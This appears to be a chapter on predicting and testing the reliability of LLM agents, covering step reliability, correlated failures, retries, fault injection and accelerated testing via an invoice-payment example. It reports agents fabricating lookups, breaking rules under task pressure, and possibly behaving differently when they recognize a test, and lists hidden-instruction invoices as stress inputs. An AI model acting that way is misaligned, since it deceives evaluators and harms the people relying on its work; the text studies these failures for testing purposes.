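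Deployment age and calendar time advance together, so no chart can separate the effects of an ageing memory from those of outside changes. To tell them apart, the company could run the current agent and a copy with its launch-day memory on the same new invoices once a month, with payments blocked. Both should also process a fixed set of invoices from the first month. If only the current agent has got worse, its memory is the likely cause. If both do worse on the new invoices but not on the old ones, the work has changed. If both do worse even on the old ones, the provider may have altered the model without renaming it. The current agent should take these tests with a duplicate of its memory, which the company then deletes. Otherwise, its memory may contain the previous month's answers.

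## Predicting a long run from step reliability, retries and redundancy

Teams often test an agent on single steps or short tasks and then need to forecast a much longer run. The forecast is a simple calculation if the steps fail independently. But an agent's errors are usually correlated, both within a run and between copies of the same agent, which can change the forecast by a factor of ten or more.

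### The series rule

Suppose that a run has H steps, that each step succeeds with probability r whatever happened before it, and that one failed step ruins the run. The probability of success is then

R = r^H.

The rule also holds for a machine that stops when any one of its parts fails. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right completes a 100-step run only 37% of the time. At 99.9% a step, it completes 90% of such runs. Solving for r gives the step reliability that a target requires:

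r = R^(1/H).

The table turns this into the highest error rate that each target allows.

| Target for the whole run | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 error in 15 steps | 1 in 145 | 1 in 1,443 |
| 90% | 1 in 95 | 1 in 950 | 1 in 9,500 |
| 99% | 1 in 995 | 1 in 9,950 | 1 in 99,500 |

For targets of 90% or more, the permitted error rate is close to (1 − R)/H. The invoice agent processes 160 invoices a day and pays one in 1,000 wrongly, so its chance of a day without a wrong payment is 0.999^160, or 85%. To have no wrong payments on 99% of days, it could pay only about one invoice in 16,000 wrongly, which is an MTBF of about 800 task-hours.

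The exponent also magnifies uncertainty about r. An agent that makes 10 errors in 1,000 test steps has an estimated step reliability of 99%, but the 95% interval for its chance of completing 100 steps runs from about 16% to 62%.

Testing single steps doesn't save much work either. To show with 95% confidence that an agent makes fewer than one error in 950 steps, a team needs about 2,850 steps without an error. The team could instead run the agent 29 times for 100 steps without a failure to show, with the same confidence, that it completes at least 90% of such runs. That takes about as many steps and doesn't require the steps to be independent.

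### Averaging step reliabilities

Mittal tested nine models on four kinds of synthetic task and reports a mean step reliability of 0.61. The paper uses this figure and the series rule to project a success rate of 0.42 for tasks of eight steps, the length it assigns to GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. But the series rule gives 0.61 to the eighth power, which is 0.02. The discrepancy is proportionally larger at 100 steps, where the paper projects 0.24 and the series rule gives practically zero.

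The paper doesn't explain how it did the averaging. Most likely, it projected success for each combination of model and task and then averaged the projections. An invented example with three groups of combinations reproduces its figures almost exactly. In this example, 24% of the combinations never make an error, 27% get 95% of steps right, and 49% get 23% right, so the mean step reliability is 0.61.

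| Steps | Mittal's projection | 0.61 to the power of the number of steps | Average over the three groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| 15 | 0.36 | 0.0006 | 0.37 |
| 20 | 0.33 | 0.00005 | 0.34 |
| 30 | 0.30 | 0.0000004 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.24 | practically 0 | 0.24 |

Other groupings would also fit, but all of them must include a sizeable share of nearly perfect combinations. A step reliability of 0.97 gives less than a 5% chance of completing 100 steps, so an average of 0.24 at that length requires at least a fifth of the combinations to have a step reliability above 0.97.

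If this reconstruction is right, about a quarter of the combinations would always succeed, another quarter would succeed two times in three, and half would almost never succeed. The slow decline from 0.42 to 0.24 would come mainly from failures in the middle group. Neither 0.42 nor 0.02 could then be used to predict how a particular agent would do on eight steps.

The same thing happens on a smaller scale when one agent does mixed work. Suppose half of its 100-step runs are routine, with a step reliability of 0.999, and half are difficult, with 0.98. Applying the series rule to the mean, 0.9895, gives a success rate of 35%. The true rate is 52%, the average of 90% for routine runs and 13% for difficult ones. The team should therefore apply the series rule to each kind of work separately and weight the results by the operational profile.

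*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (Tran-Truong and Le, 2026) proves a general form of this result for repeated runs that share some hidden condition, such as the difficulty of the task. If the chance of success varies with that condition, the chance that all k runs succeed is higher than the average success rate raised to the power k. The proof uses only the fact that p^k curves upward, so it also applies to the steps of a run. The same variation makes the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds lower than the formula for independent runs gives, so retries help less than that formula suggests.

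### Slips that the agent can correct

The series rule treats every error as fatal, but agents correct many of their errors. In 400 task-hours, the invoice agent made about 80,000 tool calls and had 1,208 faults, of which 8 ended in a wrong payment. Applied to faults, the rule would put the chance of a day without a wrong payment at one in tens of billions, when the real chance is 85%.

The three-state model in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (clean, contaminated, failed) allows for correction. As before, q is the chance per step that a clean run becomes contaminated, and b is the chance that a contaminated run fails for good. The chance of recovery is now v, because r stands for the step reliability. If C and X are the shares of runs that are clean and contaminated after a given step, the shares one step later are

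C′ = (1 − q) × C + v × X

X′ = q × C + (1 − v − b) × X.

An invoice agent might contaminate a run by misreading a supplier's bank account number and keeping the wrong number in its context. The run fails when the agent pays into that account. The figures in the table come from starting at C = 1 and repeating the two lines 100 times, with a 3% chance of a slip and a 5% chance that a contaminated run fails at each step. The values are the paper's illustrations, except for the middle recovery rate, which is added here for comparison.

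| Chance of recovery per step | Clean after 100 steps | Contaminated but still running | Failed | Mean steps to failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 6% | 89% | 53 |
| 5% | 23% | 8% | 69% | 87 |
| 25% | 58% | 6% | 36% | 220 |

The mean number of steps to failure has a simple formula:

(v + b) / (q × b) + 1/b.

A slip becomes fatal with probability b/(v + b), so a run has an average of (v + b)/b slips, including the fatal one. Each slip comes after an average of 1/q clean steps, and the run spends an average of 1/b steps contaminated in total. With 25% recovery, one slip in six is fatal, and the run lasts an average of 200 clean steps and 20 contaminated steps.

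Recovering from errors can improve survival as much as making fewer of them. With no recovery, halving the slip rate from 3% to 1.5% raises survival at 100 steps from 11% to 31%. Leaving the slip rate at 3% but catching 5% of contaminated runs at each step also raises it to 31%.

Without recovery, more than half of the runs that survive to step 100 are contaminated. In the invoice example, such a run hasn't made a wrong payment yet, but the wrong account is already in its context.

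### Where errors enter

The same study examined 95 failed runs by multi-agent systems, mostly on question-answering tasks from a public collection. It used Claude to annotate each run under a written protocol, and traced the earliest error that led to the final failure. In the 88 runs from the main collection, this error occurred a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the error and its visible symptom was 67% of the run's length.

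Fatal slips would tend to come early even if every step were equally risky, because an early slip has more time to become fatal. If the slip rate were constant, as in the three-state model, and agents never recovered, the median fatal slip would come somewhat over a quarter of the way through a run. The observed figure is lower, which suggests that the first steps, in which the agents plan and gather facts, are riskier than the rest. The most common error was a wrong decision despite adequate information (42%), followed by fabrication (26%), such as claiming a lookup that never happened.

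In 68 of the 95 runs, the record contained evidence of the error before the run failed, but agents acted on that evidence in only 7. Agents or their tools flagged a problem in 29 runs, and some response followed in 34, usually a new plan or another attempt. None of the responses fully removed the error. Typically the agent changed its next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the problem came back in another form. Khanal and colleagues give a similar explanation for their agents' shortfall on long tasks, which is that an agent tends to persist in a wrong hypothesis once it has formed one.

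The collection doesn't show that v is near zero, because it contains only failures and so excludes runs in which an agent corrected its error and succeeded. A company that wants to estimate v has to review successful runs as well. The annotations also need checking, since the study reports no comparison between Claude and a human annotator using the same protocol. The collection includes human labels for the decisive mistake in each run, and Claude's answer was within one step of that label in 59% of cases, although the two definitions differ slightly.

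Better evidence that errors make later errors more likely comes from experiments by Sinha and colleagues, who planted wrong answers in a model's history and found that its later accuracy dropped. Observational data also suggest this. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites results for SWE-agent, a coding agent, whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall but only 57.2% after a failed edit. Harder files could explain part of that difference.

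### Testing whether a chain fits

Estimating a chain from logs is mostly counting. If agents were in some state 200 times and moved from it to a second state 50 times, the estimated probability of that move is 0.25. Tran-Truong and Le automate the process in a program that groups the steps of logged runs into states by features such as the type of tool, an error code or a retry, and counts the moves between them. From the table of moves between unfinished states, Q, the program calculates

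N = (I − Q)⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix. Each entry of N is the expected number of visits to one state before the run ends, starting from another. The 200 clean and 20 contaminated steps in the example above are the first row of such a matrix. With N and the chances of moving from each state to success, the program can calculate the probability of success within any number of steps, including numbers that the team never tested.

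That calculation is only as good as the chain's central assumption, that the next move depends on the current state and not on how the run got there. The program makes two checks:

- It compares the predicted times to success with the actual times in successful runs, using a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions.
- It asks whether a chain that remembers the last two states fits enough better to justify its extra parameters, using the Akaike information criterion.

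Both checks are necessary. On 15 sets of simulated runs in which the next move depended on the last two states, the timing test rejected none and the memory test rejected all 15. The program accepted all 30 sets simulated from a chain in which the next move depended only on the current state.

In the main test, Tran-Truong and Le used a chain to simulate 400 runs for each of seven agent frameworks, then fitted a chain to half of the runs and compared it with the other half. The fitted chain passed for all seven, and its predicted probability of success at a given number of steps was never off by more than 0.053. This shows that the program can recover a chain when one exists, but Tran-Truong and Le say it doesn't prove that real agents behave like one. The public collection that the frameworks came from lacks the step-level detail needed to test that.

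Contamination makes that real test harder. A log shows that the agent called the payment tool but not that the bank account in the agent's context is wrong, so clean and contaminated steps look the same. The next move then depends on an earlier slip as well as the current label, which a simple chain doesn't allow. The memory test might detect this if the slip was recent, but probably not if it happened 50 steps earlier. Tran-Truong and Le propose hidden Markov models, which infer unobserved states, as future work. A company with few runs could have someone read a sample and label the contaminated steps.

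### Copies that fail together

An agent's success rate on a task can also rise if the company runs several copies. Three copies that each succeed 90% of the time all fail together once in 1,000 tasks, provided that they fail independently. Suppose instead that a tenth of each copy's failures come from a cause that affects every copy, such as an ambiguous instruction. If p is the failure rate of one copy and β the shared fraction, k copies all fail with a probability of about

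β × p + ((1 − β) × p)^k.

In the beta-factor model, a fraction β of each copy's failures come from causes that make every copy fail at once. If each copy fails with probability p = 0.1 and β = 0.1, three copies fail together with probability 0.01 + 0.09³ = 0.0107, or about once in 90 tasks.

| Copies | Independent failures | One tenth shared | One half shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 19 |
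| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 93 | 1 in 20 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 20 |

Extra copies can't prevent failures that all the copies share, so those failures limit how reliable the system can be. If a tenth of failures are shared, a third copy is useful but a fifth adds almost nothing.

These figures also assume that something can pick out the correct answer when the copies disagree. For code, a test suite may do this. If the copies can only vote, two wrong copies can outvote the correct one, so three independent copies that are each right 90% of the time give the right answer 97.2% of the time.

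Software engineers once hoped to get independent failures by having separate programmers write the same program and letting the versions vote. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986) tested this with 27 versions that students at two American universities wrote from one specification. The program had to decide, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version ran on a million random inputs. Six versions never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of inputs. Two or more versions failed on the same input 1,255 times, about ten times as often as independence would predict from the versions' individual failure rates. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once.

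Those students worked separately, whereas copies of an agent share weights, prompts and tools, so their failures should overlap more. Results from fresh retries support this. *Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026) compiled figures for two coding agents that started afresh on each attempt. USEagent solved 33.2% of its tasks at the first attempt and 49.5% within five, whereas five independent attempts would have solved 86.7%. OpenHands solved 26.8% at the first attempt and 44.1% within five, compared with 79.0% for independent attempts. Yang attributes the gap to tasks that are hard on every attempt, the same effect that made METR's repeated runs agree so often.

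The USEagent figures would fit a simple model where the agent always fails on half the tasks and has a two-in-three chance of solving each of the others on any attempt. If so, a sixth attempt would solve almost no additional tasks.

Shared causes of failure can also lie outside the model. In the collection of failed runs described above, a provider's content filter stopped 26 of the 58 runs by one system, and in 25 of them the harness then produced a final answer that no agent had written. Running three copies through that provider would probably have triggered the same filter three times.

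The value of redundant agents also depends on what information each one receives. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study that deliberately corrupted messages between agents in 29,000 runs. Teams in which every agent could message all the others still completed 53% of tasks, because the correct information survived on another route, while teams that worked in sequence or under a hierarchy completed about 3%. A second agent that reads only the first one's summary is therefore a weak safeguard, even if it runs on a different model.

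### Retrying after a failure

Most retries differ from copies in one respect. The failed attempt often stays in the context, where it can mislead the next one. Yang's model gives the first attempt a chance of success p₀ and every later attempt a lower chance p₁. The probability of success within K attempts is then

1 − (1 − p₀) × (1 − p₁)^(K−1).

Yang tested the model on results that the company Verdent published for its coding agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues. The agent solved 76.1% of the issues at the first attempt and 81.2% within three consecutive attempts, whereas three independent attempts would have solved 98.6%. The model matches the data if p₁ is 11.3%, so a contaminated attempt would be about one-seventh as likely to succeed as a first one. Yang reports that the model fits with an error below 0.001 and concludes that clearing the context before each retry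 would resolve 21% more issues for the same budget.

The close fit is weak evidence for the contamination model, because Yang calculated p₁ from the same 81.2% that the model reproduces. A model without any contamination fits equally well. Suppose that the agent can't solve 18.8% of the issues, and that it solves each of the others with probability 93.7% on every attempt, however many times it has failed. It would then solve 76.1% of all issues on the first attempt and 81.2% within three, and clearing the context would not help. This explanation is at least as plausible, because contamination can't explain the shortfall in the fresh retries by USEagent and OpenHands.

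An experiment could test whether contamination or difficulty is the explanation. The team takes issues that the agent failed on the first attempt and randomly assigns each to a retry in the same context or in a fresh one. If contamination explains everything, about 11% of the same-context retries and 76% of the fresh-context retries should succeed. If difficulty explains everything, about 20% of each group should succeed. Thirty issues in each group would be enough to distinguish these cases, though both causes may well contribute.

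Yang also gives a formula for the best number of steps per attempt when the total number of tool calls is fixed, but it is not worth using because its derivation replaces the model's own success probability with a different expression. With 100 calls, a 12% error rate per step and no contamination, the formula recommends ten attempts of ten steps, which gives a 96% chance that at least one succeeds. Under the model itself, at least one success is almost certain with a hundred attempts of one step. The more basic problem is that the task usually determines how many steps it needs.

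A clean retry doesn't help when the original instructions are at fault. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, restoring the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so the agent would have repeated it. These judgements come from reading the logs, and the study didn't rerun any agent.

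If the accounting software schedules a payment but its confirmation gets lost, an agent that retries may pay twice. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites two benchmarks that measure this kind of error. In UndoBench, simple retries after a lost confirmation duplicated the action in 53% of trials. In LIMBO, frontier models repeated an unfinished or redelivered action in 56% to 74% of episodes. An idempotency key, an identifier that lets the receiving system recognize a repeated request, cut LIMBO's rate of duplicates from 28% to 4%. The model may word the second request differently, so the harness should build the key from the supplier and invoice number instead of the request's text.

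### Choosing a second attempt

The useful question about any extra attempt is what it still has in common with the first.

| Second attempt | What it shares with the first | Errors it could correct |
|---|---|---|
| Retry in the same context | Everything | Timeouts, and mistakes that an error message explains |
| Fresh run | Model, prompt, tools, task | Chance slips, misleading context |
| Different model, same prompt | Prompt, tools, task | Some misreadings peculiar to the first model |
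| Ordinary program that compares the bank account with the supplier register | The register | Wrong accounts of every origin, unless the register is wrong |

A company can measure how many errors the copies share before paying for extra ones. Suppose it replays 10,000 old invoices twice from fresh starts, with payments blocked. Each pass gets 10 wrong, and 7 invoices are wrong in both, with the same wrong result, so about 70% of the errors are shared. If the errors were independent, the expected overlap would be only 0.01 invoices.

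If the company then ran two copies on every invoice and sent disagreements to the clerk, it would stop about 3 in 10 wrong payments, raising the MTBF from 50 to about 71 task-hours for twice the model cost. A third copy would stop hardly any more. If 6 of the 7 shared errors were wrong bank accounts, the register check would remove them at almost no cost. Together with the second copy, it would leave one wrong payment in 10,000 invoices, an MTBF of about 500 task-hours. These estimates are rough because they are based on so few errors, so a company that acts on them should keep counting its errors.

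## Testing faster than real use: accelerated life testing

The register check and the second copy should raise the invoice agent's MTBF to about 500 task-hours. Suppose further fixes bring the estimate to 1,000 hours, and the company wants proof before it lets the agent handle larger payments. Working eight hours each weekday, an agent with that MTBF would make one wrong payment in about six months, so waiting for failures in normal use takes too long. Makers of light bulbs and chips have the same problem, so they test many units at once, run them harder or make the conditions worse. A team can do all of this with an agent, but turning the results into a failure rate for ordinary use requires assumptions that often don't hold for agents.

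### The length of a failure-free test

Under the constant-hazard model, an agent with an MTBF of M hours gets through a test of T hours without a failure with probability exp(−T/M). To show with 95% confidence that the MTBF is at least M, the test must be so long that an agent with an MTBF of exactly M would pass only 5% of the time. Setting exp(−T/M) to 0.05 gives

T = −M × ln 0.05 = 3.0 × M.

Showing an MTBF of 1,000 hours therefore takes about 3,000 hours without a failure. One copy of the invoice agent would need 375 working days, or about 17 months.

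The shortest test allows no failures, but it rejects many good agents. The table shows longer tests that allow a few failures and give the same 95% confidence. The last column is the chance that an agent passes if its true MTBF is 5,000 hours, five times the requirement.

| Failures allowed | Test length (hours) | Chance that the better agent passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,996 | 55% |
| 1 | 4,744 | 75% |
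| 2 | 6,296 | 87% |
| 3 | 7,754 | 93% |

The company has to choose the row before the test starts. If it plans a failure-free test, sees a failure at 2,500 hours and then extends the test to 4,744 hours, an agent that doesn't meet the requirement gets a second chance to pass, so the confidence drops below 95%.

If the company still edits the prompt every two weeks, each configuration gets at most 80 task-hours, and 80 hours without a failure supports an MTBF of only 27 hours.

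Past success is weak evidence of future reliability. If every failure rate was equally plausible beforehand, an agent that has worked T hours without a failure has a T/(T + t) chance of working another t hours without one. After 3,000 failure-free hours, it has a 50% chance of another 3,000.

### Very reliable software

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long it would take to test aircraft software. A typical requirement was a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight, or a mean time to failure of 10 billion hours. Testing one copy would take an average of 1.1 million years to produce a single failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years. They quote the software-reliability researcher Littlewood, who wrote that even if a system were that reliable,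 nobody could confirm it in an acceptable time.

The same difficulty applies to the international safety standard IEC 61508. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard recommends statistical testing of safety software but includes the caveat that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. The standard also cites Littlewood and Strigini (1993) on how much anyone can establish about software that needs to be this reliable.

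Butler and Finelli found that testing can be fast enough for software that seldom has to act. Testing time depends on the number of inputs and the time each takes to test. If a system receives one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, testing it against the one-in-a-billion requirement takes only 16 days. They doubted this would help much in practice, because slow systems usually need more time per input, and checking an answer often takes longer than producing it.

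Checking the results also limits how fast many agents can be tested. To show that the invoice agent pays fewer than one invoice in a million wrongly, the company would need about 3 million invoices without an error. A thousand copies of the agent, taking three minutes per invoice, could process them in about a week. But if a clerk spent one minute checking each payment, the checks would take 50,000 hours. The test is practical only with invoices whose correct payments are already in the company's ledger.

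### Many copies for a short time

Three hundred copies running for ten hours also add up to 3,000 task-hours, and the test takes less than a day. The two tests are equivalent only if the hazard is constant. With a Weibull hazard, n copies running for t hours have an expected number of first failures close to

n × (t/α)^γ,

as long as few of them fail. Suppose an agent never restarts, and its hazard has shape 2 and a characteristic life of 200 hours. On average it fails after 177 hours. Yet 300 copies running for ten hours would produce only 0.75 failures on average, so the agent has a 47% chance of passing a test that is supposed to show an MTBF of 1,000 hours. None of the copies gets old enough to show the problem. With a falling hazard the error goes the other way, because the test consists entirely of the failure-prone early hours.

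The evidence on whether agents have a constant hazard within a run is mixed, so it is safest to make the test runs as long as the real ones. The invoice agent starts a new run every morning, so 375 copies running for one eight-hour day match its daily work well. But every copy's memory would be only a day old, unlike the real agent's. The company could instead give the copies memories saved after different periods of use, such as one month, six months and a year.

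The copies also need to work on different tasks. At 20 invoices an hour, 3,000 task-hours require 60,000 invoices. If the company has only 6,000 and uses each one ten times, errors will cluster on the same invoices, and any kind of invoice missing from the 6,000 never gets tested. *Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about benchmarks, that more runs of the same tasks don't replace new tasks.

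### How engineers accelerate hardware tests

When normal use takes too long even with many units, hardware engineers raise the stress. They measure how long units last at several high levels of heat, voltage or load, fit a law that relates life to stress, and use it to calculate the life under normal conditions. For failures that come from chemical or diffusion processes, the usual choice is the Arrhenius law. It gives the acceleration factor, which is life in normal use divided by life under test:

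AF = exp[(Eₐ/k) × (1/T_use − 1/T_test)].

The temperatures are in kelvin, k is Boltzmann's constant (8.617 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts per kelvin), and Eₐ is the activation energy, which determines how strongly heat speeds up the process.

Suppose a type of chip has a median life of 500 hours at 125°C and 1,470 hours at 105°C. Solving the formula for Eₐ gives 0.70 electronvolts. The acceleration factor between the normal temperature of 55°C and 125°C is therefore 78, so the chips should have a median life of 39,000 hours in normal use, or about four and a half years.

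The answer is sensitive to small errors, because the normal temperature lies far outside the tested range. An activation energy of 0.6 would give an acceleration factor of 42, and 0.8 would give 145.

The method works only if the stress speeds up the failure mechanism that operates in normal use and adds no new one. An oven hot enough to melt solder would destroy chips in minutes, but engineers could not use that result to predict how long the chips would last on a desk. To check that the mechanism is the same, engineers open failed units and see what broke. They also compare the Weibull shape parameter across temperatures, because stress that only speeds up the same mechanism shortens the characteristic life without changing the shape.

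### Three ways to accelerate an agent test

Hong and colleagues adapted reliability testing to AI in *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2021). Pan and colleagues describe three kinds of acceleration in Hong's framework: more use, harder input data and a harsher environment. The table applies them to the invoice agent.

| Acceleration | What the company does | How it could mislead |
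|---|---|---|
| More use | Replays old invoices day and night on many copies | Misses failures tied to the calendar, such as expired passwords, and may add new ones, such as hitting a provider's rate limit |
| Harder inputs | Adds blurred scans, credit notes, suppliers with similar names and invoices with hidden instructions | Real mail contains far fewer of these |
| Harsher environment | Makes the purchase-order lookup time out, return half a record or change its format | May provoke behaviour that rare faults never would |

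Running a system more often than it runs in service is the only form of accelerated life testing that doesn't require a law relating life to stress. If an agent handles one request a day in service and takes three minutes for each, 3,000 requests take 150 hours to test but represent about eight years of service.

For the other two, Pan and colleagues recommend experimental designs that vary several factors together. Five scan qualities, five kinds of supplier and four fault rates make 100 combinations. A space-filling design picks a small number of them, spread evenly over the range, so the team can estimate the effect of each factor.

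### Injecting faults

Software engineers have long made a system's environment worse on purpose. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) traces "chaos engineering", the deliberate breaking of parts of a running service, to a set of Netflix tools called the Simian Army.

AgentChaos, a tool by Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), tests agents by injecting faults at the network layer. It intercepts and alters the replies from the company that hosts the agent's language model, so the agent's own code needs no changes. It has six basic faults: a server error, a timeout, an empty reply, a reply cut to 30% of its length, garbled characters and a reply in the wrong format. Each can affect the text or the tool calls in a reply, and can occur once, on every model call, on 30% of model calls or on the first three. These 48 combinations and 17 special cases make 65 configurations.

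The team tested five agent systems with four language models. The table shows how many percentage points four of the systems lost, on average across the faults, on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems.

| System | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Seed-1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MapCoder (a pipeline of stages) | 48.6 | 49.3 | 46.5 | 46.8 |
| MAD (agents that debate) | 24.2 | 18.3 | 17.7 | 19.1 |
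| AutoGen (agents in conversation) | 19.4 | 21.4 | 15.4 | 20.0 |
| EvoMAC (agents that revise their own set-up) | 18.5 | 23.5 | 19.9 | 20.6 |

In the table, MapCoder is the worst by a wide margin with all four models, but the order of the other three architectures changes. EvoMAC loses least with Claude and second most with every other model. The table therefore only partly supports the conclusion on the project's website, which is that the ranking is identical for all four models, so the architecture determines robustness and the model's capability doesn't.

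The fifth system, Mini-SE, lost less than one point, but on a different and harder benchmark. If an agent solves few tasks to begin with, its score can't fall far, so this small drop isn't comparable with the others.

Systems often detected server errors and timeouts and retried. Truncated replies did the most damage because they looked like valid output and passed through unnoticed. When the team tried to diagnose failures from the agent's output, it identified truncation only 4.3% of the time.

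*AgentCheck* (2026), which alters the responses of an agent's tools, found a similar pattern. It tested five agent configurations ten times on each of twelve faults. On average, the agents passed between 8.6 and 10 of the ten tests when a tool failed to run properly, but between 4.2 and 5.2 when the tool returned bad data. A company that tests only timeouts would probably overestimate its agent's reliability.

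The average over the 65 faults in AgentChaos depends on which faults the team chose to include, so it isn't a failure rate for real use. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) tried to choose faults more realistically by collecting bug reports and discussions from 1,774 public projects that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting the two. A language model sorted 57,240 threads by type of failure and persistence, and two researchers checked a sample of 117, mostly agreeing with each other. Of the failures they used, 71% were explicit errors, 19% were wrong or malformed content and 10% were delays or missing replies. Permanent faults made up 91% of the total.

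They then injected faults in these proportions into three agent frameworks, each tested with a 20-billion-parameter model and a 120-billion-parameter model, on 25 tasks repeated three times. Another language model scored task completion, and the average score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The larger model lost at least as large a share of its score as the smaller one, and it finished slightly fewer runs (91.1% against 95.6%).

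In 12% of the runs with fault injection on, no fault occurred, in some cases because the agent never called a tool. Excluding those runs, the score dropped by 67% instead of 60%. Some agents also gave plausible answers without using the tools properly, but they did this almost as often when nothing was broken. An invoice agent might similarly approve a payment without looking up the purchase order, a mistake that is easy to miss as long as the payments happen to be right.

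Iannillo and colleagues emphasize that their proportions describe reported failures, not how often tools fail in operation. They call the mixture a stress profile because people report permanent faults more often than faults that disappear on the next attempt. The profile shows what tends to break, but a company still needs its own logs to know how often those failures occur.

### Acceleration factors from adversarial conversations

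*Time-To-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) offers the closest thing to a life-stress law for language models. It measures how long a model sticks to a correct answer when a user keeps challenging it. Nine models answered 700 questions. When the first answer was correct, the user followed up with up to eight messages that cast doubt on it, claimed expertise, appealed to emotion or were rude. The first wrong answer counted as the failure, and conversations with no wrong answer after eight rounds counted as survivors. The data cover 36,951 rounds.

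Li and colleagues fitted accelerated failure time models, which assume, as the Arrhenius method does, that stress stretches or shrinks the time to failure:

ln T = μ + σε.

Here T is the round of the first wrong answer, μ depends on the conversation, σ is a scale and ε is random. A change of Δμ multiplies the time to failure by exp(Δμ), called the acceleration factor. A factor below 1 means earlier failure, the reverse of the hardware convention. The main measure of stress was how far the meaning of each message was from that of the previous one. For GPT-4o, abrupt jumps had a factor of about 0.15, so a conversation would fail in roughly a seventh of the time. On 140 held-out conversations, a warning system based on one of the models raised an alarm before the failure in 76% of the conversations that failed and gave a false alarm in 19% of those that didn't.

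Some of the results are hard to believe. Li and colleagues report that the total distance travelled over a conversation protects against failure, with factors between 1.4 and 2.6. But conversations that survive longer have more messages and so accumulate more distance, which could produce the same result without any protection. The paper also calls the quarter of conversations with the most accumulated drift the high-risk group, which contradicts the claim that distance is protective. And one model has a prediction error of 0.000 at round eight, which is too low for a genuine forecast and suggests that information about the outcome leaked into the model or the scoring.

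Even if the factors were sound, the study would give only the effect of stress within the test. Extrapolating to ordinary use would require knowing how its measure of stress behaves in conversations with real customers, whose messages don't follow the test's eight templates. Li and colleagues list the single benchmark and the eight-round cap among the study's limitations.

### Why stress results don't convert into failure rates

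No known law relates the difficulty of a prompt or the rate of tool faults to how long an agent runs before failing in real use. An engineer can calculate how halving the excess heat affects a chip, but has to measure how halving the number of blurred scans affects an agent.

Scaling test results down in proportion to the field fault rate can give badly wrong predictions. Suppose the invoice agent repeats a failed lookup once and makes a wrong payment only if both attempts fail. If each attempt fails independently with probability f, the chance of a wrong payment is f². In a test with f = 50%, a quarter of the payments go wrong. Scaling this down in proportion to a field rate of 1% predicts wrong payments in 0.5% of cases, but the correct figure under these assumptions is 0.01%. If real faults are outages that last several minutes, the second attempt fails whenever the first does, and the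 figure is close to 1%. The test therefore has to copy the duration of faults from real logs.

Stress can also add a failure mechanism that normal use doesn't have. In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, Jiang and Tang (2026) argue that agents break rules when following them stands in the way of finishing the task. In a preliminary experiment with a travel-planning test, they lengthened the task to more than fifty steps or made the tools return errors and incomplete replies. Both changes made the models break more rules, and compliance with the user's explicit requirements fell more than compliance with common-sense ones.

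That experiment doesn't show why the agents broke the rules, since a longer task also gives them more chances to forget one. In the main experiments, Jiang and Tang set up tasks in which breaking a rule was the most obvious way to succeed, such as a deadline that only a forbidden flight could meet. Failure rates from these tasks measure how an agent behaves under that pressure, not how often the pressure arises in real use. An invoice agent might start paying without purchase orders if its lookup fails all morning, even if it would never do so after an occasional timeout.

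Unlike a chip in an oven, an agent may also recognize a test and behave differently in it. Forty blurred invoices in a row, or payments that never clear, could reveal the test. The company can hide the faults in replayed real mail and check whether the agent handles the ordinary invoices as it does in service, with about as many tool calls and handovers. No formula can correct for the difference if the agent behaves differently.

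Despite these limits, a stress test can still be useful. If it makes the agent fail in 40% of cases, it reveals a weakness that the company can fix, even if the conditions are unrealistic. But a test meant to estimate a failure rate needs either realistic conditions or a known way to convert its results to those conditions.

To check whether the results can be extrapolated to a fault rate of 1%, the company can run the test at several higher rates, say 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%, and examine the failures at each. Extrapolation is reasonable if the number of wrong payments per fault stays the same and the payments go wrong for the same reasons. If new kinds of mistake appear at 40%, the company should leave that level out of the calculation.

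### Reweighting by the operational profile

The workable substitute for a life-stress law is to weight separate failure rates by the operational profile, as the company did with its month-end corrections. With wᵢ for the share of real tasks of kind i and rᵢ for the failure rate on that kind,

field failure rate = Σ wᵢ × rᵢ.

For example, an agent might fail on 40% of tasks with a tool fault and 2% of the others. If half of the tasks in a test have a tool fault, the failure rate in the test is 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 2% = 21%. If only 1% of real tasks have a tool fault, the failure rate in the field is 0.01 × 40% + 0.99 × 2% ≈ 2.4%.

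Most of the 2.4% comes from tasks without a fault, so the stress test isn't the most precise way to estimate it. With 1,000 tasks split evenly, the standard error is 0.62 percentage points, compared with 0.48 for a random sample of 1,000 real tasks. But the random sample would contain only about ten tasks with a fault, too few to show that the agent fails on 40% of them. The stress test measures that figure to within a few points, so the company can predict what happens if conditions change. If a bad software update caused tool faults in 10% of tasks, the overall failure rate would rise to 5.8%.

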